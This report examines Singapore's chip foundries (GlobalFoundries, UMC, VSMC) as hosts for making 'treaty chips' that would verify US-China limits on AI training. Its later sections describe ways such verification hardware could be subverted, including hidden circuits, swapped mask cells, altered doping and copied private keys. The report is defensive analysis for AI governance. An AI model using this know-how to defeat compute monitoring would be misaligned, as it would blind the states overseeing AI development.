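# Singapore as a host for making AI treaty chips

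## What is a treaty chip, and why consider making it in Singapore?

A treaty chip is a computer chip that checks or enforces compliance with an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), and that rival states must both be able to trust. No such agreement exists, and no country has put such a chip into service. But researchers who study how the United States and China might verify limits on AI have described several devices that would need one, under names such as "guarantee processor" and "network tap". Each country would suspect a chip made in the other's factories, so one option is to make it in a third country. Singapore, a Southeast Asian city-state with an established chip industry and close ties to both powers, is a plausible candidate.

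The interest in hardware arises because training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised processors, called AI accelerators, running for months in data centres. Inspectors can count processors, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that computing hardware is the easiest of AI's main inputs to place under controls that other states can check. Such checks matter because a state has little reason to bind itself if it cannot detect cheating by its rival. The paper compares the problem with the end of the Cold War, when new methods of verifying missiles helped to make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible.

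A treaty chip could, for example, sit in a small box on the cables that carry data between AI servers. As data passes, the chip computes a hash, a short string of characters derived from the data by a fixed mathematical procedure. The same data always gives the same hash, and it is practically impossible to find different data that would produce it. The chip then signs the hash and the time with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. The box sends out the hash, time and signature as a report, while the traffic itself stays with the operator. Inspectors hold a matching public key, which lets them confirm that this chip issued the report and that nobody has altered it since.

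To check the reports later, an inspector picks a few periods, and the operator hands over the original traffic for them inside a secured facility that protects it from copying. Software there recomputes the hashes. If they match the signed ones, the operator has produced the true data, and further tests can compare it with the work that the operator declared. For instance, an operator who claimed to be answering customers' questions would have trouble explaining traffic from the training of a new model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts such network taps as one of six layers of verification, alongside measures such as security features inside AI chips, power sensors and whistleblower programmes. It also warns that many of these technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested.

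This works only if the chip does what its design specifies. A signature proves which chip issued a report, but not that the chip hashed the real traffic. The chip could contain a backdoor, a hidden change that lets someone spy on it, disable it or falsify its reports. If a Chinese company made the chip for a box in a Chinese data centre, American officials would worry that the chip signs hashes of harmless traffic while a forbidden training run goes on. If an American company made it, Chinese officials would worry that it leaks the models passing through, or that Washington could use it to halt the servers in a crisis. In an American data centre, the two sides' worries would be reversed. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, note that a thief might need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model. They also cite the suspicion that the US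 National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG.

A treaty chip needs a different kind of factory from an AI accelerator. A chip's node is the generation of its manufacturing process, labelled in nanometres, and a smaller number generally means more densely packed transistors. Accelerators use the newest nodes because their makers compete on speed and energy use. A mature node is an older process, here 22 nanometres and above. Harack and colleagues argue that verification hardware placed outside the AI chip can often use older processes, since jobs such as sensing and transmitting data do not need top performance. Whether an older process is enough depends on the job. Hashing all the traffic among thousands of accelerators takes a lot of computation, and Baker and colleagues still list the design and manufacture of suitable taps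 as an open problem.

An older manufacturing process also makes chips easier for a suspicious buyer to check. A leading chip has tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no method that images them all without destroying the chip. Nor can anyone prove that two finished chips are identical, so cutting one open reveals little about the next. Simple chips with much larger features are easier to examine, though the practical limits are still unsettled. Leading foundries (companies that manufacture chips designed by others), such as Taiwan's TSMC, would also resist foreign inspectors on their newest production lines, where they have more trade secrets to protect than on older ones.

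The quantities would probably be modest. Factories make chips on silicon discs called wafers, usually 200 or 300 millimetres across. A 300-millimetre wafer holds roughly 1,300 chips of 50 square millimetres. Harack and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI accelerators, shipped 3.76 million data-centre processors in 2023. If every eight of those shared one treaty chip, that year's shipments would require 470,000 treaty chips, or about 360 wafers before allowing for defects. The chip size and the ratio are guesses, but even ten times as many wafers would be a small order for a large commercial factory. A treaty fab (a factory, or a production line inside one, that makes treaty chips under international oversight) could therefore be small, though controlling it would be harder than producing enough chips.

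### Who would make the chip

Aarne and Petrie describe how states could jointly oversee chip production. Their proposed device is a guarantee processor, a secure chip that accompanies an AI accelerator and certifies how its owner uses it, but the same method would work for a network tap. An international body would first settle on a design, either by reviewing an existing one or by having engineers from rival states draw up a new one and justify each choice to one another. It would then monitor the factory, where machines could be locked to the approved design so that making anything else would require the body's authorisation. Each major bloc would keep staff on site, and someone other than the manufacturer would test the chips. Aarne and Petrie think an attacker would find it extremely difficult to defeat all these layers at once. The parties would still have to trust that their inspectors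 understand the machines well enough to notice a subtle change, and that the host state will keep admitting them.

Duplicate production requires less cooperation. Each bloc makes its own chip to the same specification, every output passes through both chips, and the device locks if they disagree. If a backdoor made the American chip give a false report, the Chinese chip's output would not match, and vice versa, so each side needs to trust only its own chip to catch a false report. Countries outside the two blocs could rely on the pair as long as they believed the blocs were not colluding. However, both sides must also trust the part that compares the outputs and the enclosure that protects it. For the enclosure, Aarne and Petrie suggest using several, one inside another, from different blocs. Either side could also stop the device by making its own chip give a wrong answer, so duplication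 may protect the truth of the reports better than it protects the operator from sabotage.

Production in a third country has received much less attention. The closest ideas concern data centres. Harack and colleagues want the parties to build and secure a neutral data centre together, where they could run confidential checks on each other's data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also discusses a data centre that all parties trust, with a neutral country as a possible site. Applied to chips, the idea would give the treaty fab a host state, meaning the country on whose territory and under whose law the fab operates. Joint oversight would still be necessary, because the host's officials, the factory's owner or a rival's agents could tamper with the chips, for example by adding backdoors. But neither rival could send its own police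 into the factory or expel the other's inspectors by decree. In exchange, both would have to trust the host to keep its promises when one of them pressures it.

Engineers may also find a way to avoid needing a chip that both sides trust. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a gateway on the wires between a data centre and the outside world that needs no such processor. The gateway uses passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre without computing anything. When it needs random numbers, the two sides generate them with a coin-flip protocol. In the usual form of such a protocol, each side commits to a secret bit before either reveals its own, and they combine the two, so the result is random if at least one side was honest. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as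 much as a small team of engineers for a few months. If the gateway works, it would weaken the case for building a treaty fab anywhere, although the facility that later examines the recorded data would still have to satisfy both governments.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Governments have not yet agreed on any terms for a treaty chip to check, though researchers have drafted some. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require AI hardware to stay switched off wherever verification could not give enough assurance. Official diplomacy is at a far earlier stage. On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a US-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next day, China's State Council called the dialogue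 the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both statements, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with the next round due in or by November. Their passages on the dialogue include no limits on AI development and no inspections.

On 20 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The two presidents had met in Shenzhen the day before. China's account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. On 10 November, Bessent had said he expected the two countries to share practices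 for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). By 21 November, neither government had published a way to check the commitment on military decisions, and it was unclear whether the dialogue's promised exchange had taken place. The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

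### Singapore as the host state

A web search and a search of research preprints found no published proposal to make treaty chips in Singapore. The closest result was Ang (2026), *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore*, which covers the city's appeal as a neutral base for AI companies. Work on verification offers little help in choosing a host. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, covers technical feasibility but not the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems that would largely determine the choice of host state. The argument for Singapore therefore has to draw on separate research into verification, chip manufacturing and the country's foreign policy.

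Singapore already has working chip factories, which concentrate on mature-node chips for appliances, cars and industrial equipment, according to an article published by EDB, the government's Economic Development Board. It also maintains ties with both the United States and China. A study from the Belfer Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, describes Singapore's leaders as consistently refusing to choose between the two, and Ang found American and Chinese AI firms opening offices there. Singapore also has a reputation for enforcing its laws. Ruben Durante, an economist at the National University of Singapore interviewed by Fortune (2025), listed strong governance and regulatory credibility among the country's attractions. This reputation matters as much as the machinery, because both rivals would depend on the host's police and courts to keep intruders out of a treaty fab and let inspectors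 in.

The objections to Singapore are serious. It is a small state that depends on trade, and either the United States or China could do it great economic harm. It is also closer to Washington in some respects than a neutral host ought to be. When the United States launched Pax Silica, a declaration on AI supply chains, in 2025, Singapore was the only Southeast Asian country to sign. Durante called it a "trusted node" of the kind Washington seeks, a description that could make Beijing wary. American trust also has limits. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a US rule announced on 16 November 2026 requires licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore and four other countries, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. A more basic difficulty is that foreign companies own Singapore's large chip factories and depend on American tools to run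 them. The Singaporean government could offer a treaty fab land, law and protection, but it could not guarantee on its own that production would continue.

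## Which chip factories does Singapore have, and who controls them?

Singapore has 25 factories that make chips on wafers, according to an industry association count reported in The Straits Times' *Singapore is now a key player in the global chip industry* (2026). Foreign companies own the large ones. Three of these companies matter most for a treaty chip because they are foundries with large mature-node lines in production or about to start. They are GlobalFoundries, which has its headquarters in New York State; United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), which is Taiwanese; and VisionPower Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (VSMC), a joint venture between a Taiwanese company and a Dutch one.

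### The industry in figures

Singapore's chip industry began with assembly in 1968, when the American company National Semiconductor opened a plant that tested and packaged chips. In 1984 the Italian company SGS, a predecessor of STMicroelectronics, opened the country's first fab, which did the harder work of making chips on wafers. By 2000 Singapore had 13 fabs, and in Asia only Taiwan and South Korea had more.

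The figures for the industry's present size come mostly from the government. EDB puts it at close to 6% of gross domestic product (GDP) and more than 35,000 jobs, according to The Straits Times' *Semiconductor firm VSMC opens first plant in Singapore, to create 1,600 jobs* (September 2026). Tan (2026), in *Speech by Minister of State Alvin Tan*, gave the same share of GDP and put the industry at 20% of manufacturing output. He also said that Singapore makes one in ten of the world's chips and one in five pieces of chip-making equipment.

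Other official figures differ. The Singapore Department of Statistics (2025) calculated that semiconductors generated 9.0% of the economy's value added in 2022, with output of S$158.6 billion. Gan (2026) told parliament in *Written reply to PQ on value of locally produced high-end AI chips* that output rose from S$100 billion in 2020 to S$133 billion in 2024. Part of the drop after 2022 probably reflects the 2023 electronics slump described in the trade ministry's Economic Survey of Singapore (2026), though the two output figures may also cover different activities. By any of these measures, the industry is too large for the government to risk lightly. Semiconductors' share of the electronics cluster's value added also grew from 45.6% in 2000 to 80.2% in 2025, according to the ministry's survey.

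Singapore's share of world chip output includes chips of every kind, so it is a poor guide to the country's capacity to make treaty chips. Micron, an American company, makes about 98% of its NAND memory (the chips that store data long-term) in Singapore, according to EDB's *Chip players in Singapore ride AI wave to bump up investments* (2026), and has committed another US$24 billion to expanding there. Those factories make Micron's own memory products, but a treaty chip would need a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. According to the same article, Singapore has no home-grown company comparable to TSMC.

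### GlobalFoundries

Singapore once had its own foundry, Chartered Semiconductor, which started with state backing in 1987, the same year as TSMC. Temasek, the state's investment company, was the majority shareholder until 2009, when an investment company owned by Abu Dhabi's government bought Chartered. The new owner then merged it into GlobalFoundries. No Singaporean state company has controlled a foundry of that size since then.

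The factories stayed in Singapore and expanded. GlobalFoundries broke ground on a 300-millimetre fab on its Singapore campus in 2021 and opened it in 2023. EDB's *Globalfoundries breaks ground on new fab in Singapore* (2021) put the investment at more than US$4 billion. Customers who had committed to buying the fab's chips supplied part of the money. EDB was also a partner, but the announcement gave no figure for the state's contribution. GlobalFoundries planned for the fab to add 450,000 wafers a year, bringing the campus total to about 1.5 million a year, or 125,000 a month.

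GlobalFoundries runs only some of its processes in Singapore. Tom's Hardware's *Trailing-edge foundry roadmaps for GlobalFoundries, UMC, and SMIC* lists four main groups there: a 28-nanometre process for ordinary digital logic, a 45-nanometre process for the radio parts of 5G phones, 40- and 55-nanometre processes for power management, and silicon photonics, in which a chip sends data as light. The company's best-known 22-nanometre process runs in Dresden and in Malta, New York. Its older processes for secure elements, small chips that protect secret keys, run in Dresden and Vermont. A secure element does part of what a treaty chip would have to do, so a customer might want one of those processes moved to Singapore. In 2021 GlobalFoundries said the new Singapore fab would serve makers of secure devices, but it did not name a process for them.

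On paper, Abu Dhabi controls GlobalFoundries Singapore, the largest of the three foundries, through a chain of ownership that spans two foreign countries. CCS's *Acquisition by GlobalFoundries Singapore Pte. Ltd. of Advanced Micro Foundry Pte. Ltd* (2026), a notice from Singapore's competition authority, records that the company is a wholly owned subsidiary of GlobalFoundries Inc. Mubadala, an investment company of the Abu Dhabi government, held about 73% of the parent after selling some shares in May 2026, according to The National's *UAE-backed GlobalFoundries wins $300 million US award to develop faster chips* (2026).

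GlobalFoundries has close and growing ties to the US government. In July 2026 GlobalFoundries (2026) announced that the US Department of Commerce would receive about 1% of its shares, alongside an expected research award of US$300 million. In October, *UAE-backed GlobalFoundries to run two chip plants under $21bn US-Japan deal* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported that the US government would take a further 4%. These stakes are too small to outvote Mubadala. But GlobalFoundries also has a US$3.1 billion contract with the US Department of Defense, and its main factory, in Malta, New York, is accredited to make chips for the American military. Chinese officials would have good reason to doubt that the company could refuse a request from the Pentagon.

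### UMC

UMC has made chips in Singapore since 2004, at Fab 12i in the Pasir Ris Wafer Fab Park. In 2022 it announced a third phase there, planning to spend US$5 billion to produce 30,000 wafers a month at 22 and 28 nanometres from late 2024, according to EDB's *UMC announces new 22nm wafer fab in Singapore*. After customers changed their orders, UMC delayed installing equipment by half a year, which DIGITIMES reported moved mass production from mid-2025 to early 2026. Commercial production began in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan semiconductor firm UMC pours billions into Singapore* (2026).

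At the opening ceremony in 2025, UMC called its 22- and 28-nanometre processes the most advanced that any foundry in Singapore offered. The new line, the third phase of the factory, makes chips for smartphone displays, low-power memory for connected devices and chips for wireless communication. 聯合新聞網's *多元產能需求驅動 台灣半導體廠擴大新加坡布局*, a Taiwanese news report from September 2026, gives about 60,000 wafers a month for the first two phases together and 12,000 to 13,000 for the third. UMC expects the third phase to reach 18,000 in the first half of 2027 and 30,000 later. The three phases together would then make about 1.08 million wafers a year, which fits UMC's statement that the expansion would take annual output past a million.

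UMC has little idle capacity in Singapore. It was using more than 90% in September, according to the same report. Evertiq's *UMC reports 17% increase in YoY second quarter revenue* (2026) gives a company-wide rate of 85% for the second quarter, with record revenue from the 22- and 28-nanometre business.

In July 2026 UMC's board approved a fourth phase in Singapore as part of a wider expansion. AsiaOne's *Taiwan's UMC raises 2026 capex, expands Singapore and Taiwan fabs* (2026) linked the expansion to demand from AI. The building's shell already stands, as UMC's chairman noted in 聯合新聞網's *因應AI需求加速成長 聯電宣布新加坡擴產及台南興建新廠*, so the company only has to fit out the cleanroom (the dust-free production hall) and buy machines. It plans to use the space first for silicon photonics and expects output in the second half of 2028.

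UMC is controlled from Taiwan, where it has its headquarters and most of its production, although its shares also trade in New York. Its largest base outside Taiwan is in Singapore, where its factories use the same processes. UMC is therefore competent to run a treaty fab, but Beijing could object to a Taiwanese operator almost as readily as to an American one, because China claims Taiwan as its territory and Taiwan relies on American support against that claim.

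UMC might also have come under American control. Reuters' *GlobalFoundries, Taiwanese chipmaker UMC consider merger, sources say* reported on 31 March 2025 that, according to two people familiar with the matter, the companies were looking into a merger that would create a larger US-based firm. According to an internal assessment described in Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries mulls UMC takeover in effort dubbed 'Project Ultron'*, the combined company would have had a quarter of its capacity in Singapore. UMC denied that it was conducting a merger. Analysts quoted by The Edge Singapore thought that Chinese regulators would be a significant hurdle, and the Taiwanese government was unlikely to let GlobalFoundries take charge.

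By December 2026 neither company had announced a deal, and they still reported their results separately. A merger would have put two of Singapore's three main foundries under one American headquarters, and Singapore would have had only a limited say in it. Any contract for a treaty fab would therefore need to specify what happens if the operator's ownership changes.

### VisionPower

VSMC is the newest of the three. Vanguard International Semiconductor, a Taiwanese foundry, owns 60% of it, and the Dutch chipmaker NXP owns 40%. They set up the venture in September 2024 and broke ground in Tampines, in eastern Singapore, that December. Taipei Times (2024) put the planned investment at US$7.8 billion.

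TSMC has no direct share in VSMC but has a good deal of influence over it. It owns about 19% of Vanguard, which gives it an indirect interest of roughly 11% in the venture. More importantly, TSMC licensed and transferred its process technology to VSMC, according to 聯合新聞網's *世界先進跨入12吋時代 VSMC新加坡新廠啟用、首期產能全數被包下*. The factory will use these processes, which range from 130 down to 40 nanometres, to make power-management chips, analogue chips, chips that mix analogue and digital circuits, and interposers, the layers that connect a processor to its memory.

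Construction took about 22 months. The fab produced its first 40-nanometre wafers in June 2026, and more than 99% of the chips passed their tests. It opened on 28 September. Focus Taiwan's *VIS-NXP JV chip fab enters initial production stage* (2026) reported that day that the fab had entered risk production, in which a factory makes early batches before the process is fully proven. VSMC expects volume production in the first quarter of 2027.

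When NXP (2024) announced the VSMC fab's groundbreaking, it gave a target of 55,000 wafers a month in 2029. The figure is now about 44,000 because the product mix has changed. Customers have already reserved all of that capacity. Chen (2026) reported in *VSMC Singapore fab fully booked as VIS weighs Fab 2* that the partners had begun a preliminary evaluation of a second fab. Vanguard's chairman, Leuh Fang, said in 聯合新聞網's *台系半導體設備鏈整廠輸出 VSMC晶圓廠產能被訂光* that new customers would have to wait for the second fab. He had not decided whether it would move to 28 nanometres.

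The table compares the three as of late 2026. Its capacity figures mix current output with planned output because the companies report capacity differently.

| Foundry | Owners | Home jurisdiction | Wafer size | Nodes in Singapore | Capacity | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | Mubadala, about 73%; other shareholders include the US government | United States (headquarters); Abu Dhabi (main owner) | 300 mm | 28 to 55 nm, plus silicon photonics | About 1.5 million wafers a year, as planned in 2021 | In production; newest fab opened in 2023 |
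| UMC | Publicly traded company | Taiwan | 300 mm | 22 and 28 nm in phase 3 | About 60,000 wafers a month in phases 1 and 2; 12,000 to 13,000 in phase 3, rising to 30,000 | In production; phase 4 due in the second half of 2028 |
| VSMC | Vanguard 60%, NXP 40% | Taiwan and the Netherlands | 300 mm | 40 to 130 nm | About 44,000 wafers a month by 2029 | Risk production; volume production due in early 2027 |

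Vanguard also has an older plant in Singapore, and NXP and TSMC jointly own another chipmaker there, SSMC. The owners of both come from jurisdictions already covered above. No Chinese company controls any of the foundries described here, which would make Singapore more acceptable to the US government as a host and less acceptable to the Chinese government.

### What the government can and cannot decide

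Singapore's government has power over where and how a factory operates. Land is scarce, and the state decides who gets it. UMC and VSMC both sit in wafer fab parks, which are industrial estates set aside for chip-making. A senior official of JTC, the state agency that develops industrial land, attended the opening of UMC's new fab. The government also grants building permits, regulates the use of water and hazardous chemicals, and issues the work passes that foreign engineers need. At a treaty fab, it could also admit American and Chinese inspectors on equal terms, give them housing near the site and put police at the gate.

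Singapore also has money to offer, as in EDB's 2021 partnership with GlobalFoundries. UMC credits strong government support with helping it build up its suppliers. The state's science agency, A*STAR, works with chip companies on research, and publicly backed schemes train engineers. In September 2026 EDB and A*STAR launched a national brand for the industry, SG Semiconductor. The Straits Times' *Singapore chip industry gets ‘SG Semiconductor’ as a national brand identity* quoted EDB's managing director, Jermaine Loy, saying that chip companies are turning to "trusted locations". He was talking about commercial investors, but a treaty fab would benefit from the same reputation.

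These tools let Singapore's government attract companies but not command them. In the clearest example, the government tried to persuade TSMC to build a fab, and TSMC chose not to commit (Ho, 2026, *Inside VSMC's Singapore fab*). Ang Wee Seng, who heads the industry association, said that companies weigh land, energy, water, talent and cost, and that Singapore's competitors offer very aggressive incentives (CNA, *Why Singapore remains a key player in the global semiconductor race*). The minister Tan See Leng said that some chip companies had put investments on hold because of export restrictions and possible tariffs (EDB, *Singapore to forge global chip partnerships*).

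Once a factory is running, its owner decides what it makes and for whom. UMC changed its production date to suit its customers, and VSMC took orders for all of its capacity. The government may not know in detail what the factories produce. When a member of parliament asked for the value of advanced AI chips made in Singapore, Gan, the trade minister, replied that companies do not disclose data on specific products. At a treaty fab, by contrast, inspectors would need a record of every wafer, and a contract or law would have to require the operator to provide it.

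Process technology is even harder for the government to obtain. A process is a long sequence of machine settings, materials and design rules that a foundry refines over years and treats as a trade secret. Even VSMC's owners, with US$7.8 billion, a site and decades of experience with smaller wafers, licensed their technology from TSMC.

Singapore's chip factories belong to companies whose home governments are not neutral. *How Singapore can become the ‘Switzerland of chips’* (Sergi and Chen, 2026) argues that the country can be a neutral place where chips, capital, talent and data come together, which is a reasonable account of the location but not of the companies that own the factories.

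### Contract, buy or build

Singapore would therefore have to pay a foreign foundry to run a line for treaty chips, buy an existing line, or build a new one.

A contract with a foundry would be the quickest option, and the volume would be easy to handle, since the earlier estimate of about 360 wafers is around 3% of what UMC's third phase makes in a month. But a foundry normally runs many customers' wafers through the same machines. Inspectors watching the treaty wafers would also see other customers' products, and workers with a legitimate reason to touch a machine could use that access to tamper with the treaty chip. The operator could wall off separate machines for the treaty chip, but it would want payment for leaving them idle most of the time.

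Full order books add to the price, because a foundry that is turning away commercial customers has little reason to take on a tiny, intrusive order unless a government makes it worthwhile. The best time to negotiate would be before a fab installs its machines. UMC is about to fit out its fourth phase, and VSMC's partners are still studying a second fab. Singapore could offer either company land, permits or a grant in return for a separate area with its own entrance. UMC would have to set aside space it now plans to use for silicon photonics, and VSMC would first have to decide to build its second fab.

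GlobalFoundries recently agreed to run a factory that a foreign government is paying for. On 13 November 2026, it broke ground in Malta, New York, on the first of two planned fabs under an agreement between the United States and Japan (GlobalFoundries 2026). Japan is investing about US$10 billion in the first fab, and GlobalFoundries will supply the technology and operate it. New York State is adding US$570 million in incentives. The fab should start up in 2029 and eventually make about 900,000 wafers a year, far more than a treaty would require.

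A similar division of roles could work in Singapore, with the treaty's parties paying for the factory and a foundry company running it. But Japan and the United States are allies, and the Malta fab will make ordinary commercial chips in the operator's home country. In Singapore, China would have to accept an operator from the other side, in a factory whose purpose is to make chips that both sides trust.

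Buying a production line would give Singapore more authority. A state-owned company could own the machines, hire the staff and write the inspectors' rights into its own rules. Chip businesses in Singapore have been sold before, including Chartered. GlobalFoundries also agreed to acquire Advanced Micro Foundry, a Singaporean specialist in silicon photonics, and the two companies notified the competition authority in February 2026. The obstacle is finding a seller while the foundries are full and expanding. The buyer would also need a licence for the process and help from the seller's engineers until its own staff could run the line. The former owner would therefore know details of the factory that might worry a suspicious government for years.

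The new owner would also have to keep the machines busy. A line that made only treaty chips would be idle for most of the year, and process quality is hard to maintain on equipment that seldom runs. Selling spare capacity to commercial customers would earn some money but bring back the problem of having other customers' wafers in a guarded factory. The parties could instead agree to pay for the idle time, as governments do for other security facilities they hope to use little.

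A new fab would let the parties design the building around inspection, with separate access, cameras and sealed storage from the start. Among existing projects, GlobalFoundries planned to spend a little over US$100,000 for each wafer of monthly capacity, UMC about US$167,000 and VSMC about US$177,000. At those rates, a line for 1,000 wafers a month would cost US$110–180 million. The true figure would be much higher, because even a small fab needs at least one of every type of machine, a cleanroom, and supplies of pure water and gases. Large fabs spread that expense over tens of thousands of wafers.

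A state-owned fab would also take years to build. VSMC is expected to start volume production a little over two years after breaking ground, and it had help from TSMC and a team of Taiwanese contractors who had long built fabs for TSMC. UMC's third phase took about four years from announcement to commercial production. A small state-owned fab might be simpler to build, but its staff would have less experience. It also wouldn't be independent, because Singapore would still need to license a process from a company such as TSMC, UMC or GlobalFoundries and persuade that company to let Chinese and American inspectors study how the process works.

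## Could these factories make a chip that both rivals can check?

UMC and GlobalFoundries could probably make a simple treaty chip in Singapore with processes they already run there, and the order would take up little of their capacity. Convincing both governments that the finished chips match the agreed design would be harder. Inspectors can compare a chip with its design under an electron microscope, but this destroys the chip, so they can only check a sample. Checking a sample is likely to reveal tampering if thousands of chips were altered, but very unlikely to if only one was. The parties would therefore also have to watch the factory and the later steps in which workers package the chips and load their secret keys.

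### Matching the chip to the processes

A treaty chip for a network tap needs a processor with circuits for hashing, a safe place for its private key, and sensors that detect tampering. The processor is the easiest of these to match to an existing manufacturing process, since either GlobalFoundries' 28-nanometre logic process or UMC's 22-nanometre one would suit it. Customers already use the UMC process for networking chips and microcontrollers (small processors that run a single device), according to Tom's Hardware.

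It is less certain that such a chip would be fast enough. Baker and colleagues estimate that around 100 gigabytes a second would pass through a tap between AI servers. A simple hashing circuit that takes in one byte per clock tick and runs at 500 million ticks a second handles half a gigabyte a second, so the chip would need about 200 of them side by side. A chip made on an older process can probably fit that many. Getting data onto the chip at the full rate is harder, because fast input circuits are difficult to build on older processes. The chip could instead record random samples of the traffic, as Baker and colleagues propose, but inspectors would then see less of it.

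The private key has to survive a power cut, so the chip usually needs permanent memory. GlobalFoundries offers magnetic memory with its 22-nanometre process, according to Tom's Hardware. UMC offers flash memory at 28 nanometres, and its main sites for that node are in Taiwan and in Xiamen, China. The list does not show either option for Singapore, but it includes only primary sites. A designer could also store the key in tiny fuses, though an attacker with a microscope may be able to read them. Another option is ordinary memory with a small battery, where disconnecting the battery erases the key.

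Tamper sensors detect signs of tampering, such as an odd voltage or light inside a package that should be dark. They are analogue circuits, which GlobalFoundries and VSMC can both make in Singapore. But much of the protection would come from the enclosure around the chip. Aarne and Petrie think that physical defences are harder to prove correct than a chip's logic, and that states may have to design new defences together.

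### From design to finished chip

Engineers write a description of what the chip should do, and software turns it into a layout, a map of every transistor and wire. Most of the layout consists of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform one logical operation. These cells come in a library specific to the factory's process. The design team also buys larger blocks, such as memory, from other companies. A backdoor could enter through the software, the cell library, the purchased blocks or the design team itself.

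The design stage may be more dangerous than the factory. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US standards agency NIST, rates the threat of a hidden circuit from 0 to 10. If the designer, the manufacturer and the firm that combines the design blocks all conspire, the threat is 10. It falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. These scores only rank the threats. The designer adds more to the threat because a designer knows which inputs are rare enough to serve as a secret trigger, whereas a manufacturer has to squeeze extra circuitry into a finished layout.

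Making the chip in Singapore would not protect against a dishonest designer, so engineers from both sides would have to review the whole design, wherever they work. They could start from an open-source security chip design that outsiders have already been able to study, such as OpenTitan, which Aarne and Petrie cite as a promising example.

A specialist workshop then turns the layout into masks, the plates a machine uses to project each layer's pattern onto the wafer. Someone with access to the layout file could swap a few standard cells before the workshop makes the masks. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) points out that one employee or a remote hacker could make the swap without the rest of the factory knowing. To prevent this, both governments could sign the approved file, and the workshop could check the signatures before using it.

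Inspectors could also examine the masks. A mask's features are usually four times as large as those on the chip, and looking at a mask does not destroy it. But foundries distort the patterns to correct for blurring when the machine prints them. Inspectors would need the foundry's correction software, which is a trade secret, to tell a correction from an alteration. It is unclear whether any workshop in Singapore could make these masks or the foundry would have to import them.

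Wafer production is the step that Singapore's foundries clearly carry out today. Machines build up the chip in layers over several weeks. A dishonest worker could use a different mask for a few wafers. A dishonest foundry could change the doping, the impurities that determine how each transistor behaves, without changing the visible pattern.

Testing equipment checks each chip on the wafer and usually again after packaging. These tests are designed to find manufacturing faults, so they will normally miss a hidden circuit that waits for a rare input. A dishonest tester could also approve chips that should have failed, which is one reason Rekhi and colleagues call testing a security-critical stage. Test connections often let the equipment read values inside the chip. Someone must permanently close these connections before the key goes in, or an attacker could use them to read the key.

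Packaging means cutting up the wafer and sealing each chip in a protective case. By then it is too late to add a circuit to the silicon, according to Rekhi and colleagues, but a worker could swap a genuine chip for a fake. It is unclear whether any plant in Singapore could now package a security chip under joint inspection.

The last step, loading the keys, may offer the simplest attack. Whoever loads a private key could keep a copy and use it to sign false reports on an ordinary computer. The chip itself would be genuine, so examining it under a microscope would not reveal the problem. A better method is for the chip to generate its own private key and release only the matching public key. Each government could also supply a secret random number for the chip to mix into the key, so that neither could work out the key alone.

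The chip's software raises a similar problem, because the designer normally holds the key that approves updates. Baker and colleagues say the parties would need a way to revoke such a key. It is also unclear whether any facility in Singapore already loads keys to this standard.

### How many wafers a treaty would need

Making the treaty chips would take little factory capacity. Suppose the parties order 5 million chips of 25 square millimetres each. At the earlier ratio of one treaty chip to eight AI accelerators, that would cover 40 million accelerators, more than ten times the number Nvidia shipped to data centres in 2023.

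A common estimate of the number of chips on a round wafer is πd²/4S − πd/√(2S), where d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of a chip. The first term divides the wafer's area by the chip's, and the second subtracts the incomplete chips at the edge. For a 300-millimetre wafer, this gives about 2,690 chips. If 90% of them work, each wafer yields about 2,425, and the order takes about 2,060 wafers. That is 7% of one month's output at a factory making 30,000 wafers a month, the rate UMC plans for its third phase. If the chip were twice as large, the order would still take less than a week of that output.

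The factories could therefore make enough chips, but a separate, supervised line would be expensive for such a small order. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC, China's largest foundry, charged between US$1,500 and US$2,500 for a 28-nanometre wafer in early 2025. At the higher price, 2,060 wafers would cost about US$5 million. The earlier estimate for a line making 1,000 wafers a month started at US$110 million, which was almost certainly too low, and that line would finish the order in about two months.

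Governments might still decide the price is worth paying. Spread over 5 million chips, US$110 million comes to US$22 per chip, and even a US$1 billion line would add US$200 per chip. Each treaty chip would monitor eight AI accelerators, which typically cost tens of thousands of dollars each.

### Comparing finished chips with the design

To check a finished chip, technicians grind or etch away its layers and photograph them with a scanning electron microscope. Software then compares the pictures with the layout. Endres Puschner of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy and his colleagues tested the method in 2023 on chips made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. That range overlaps with what Singapore's foundries offer.

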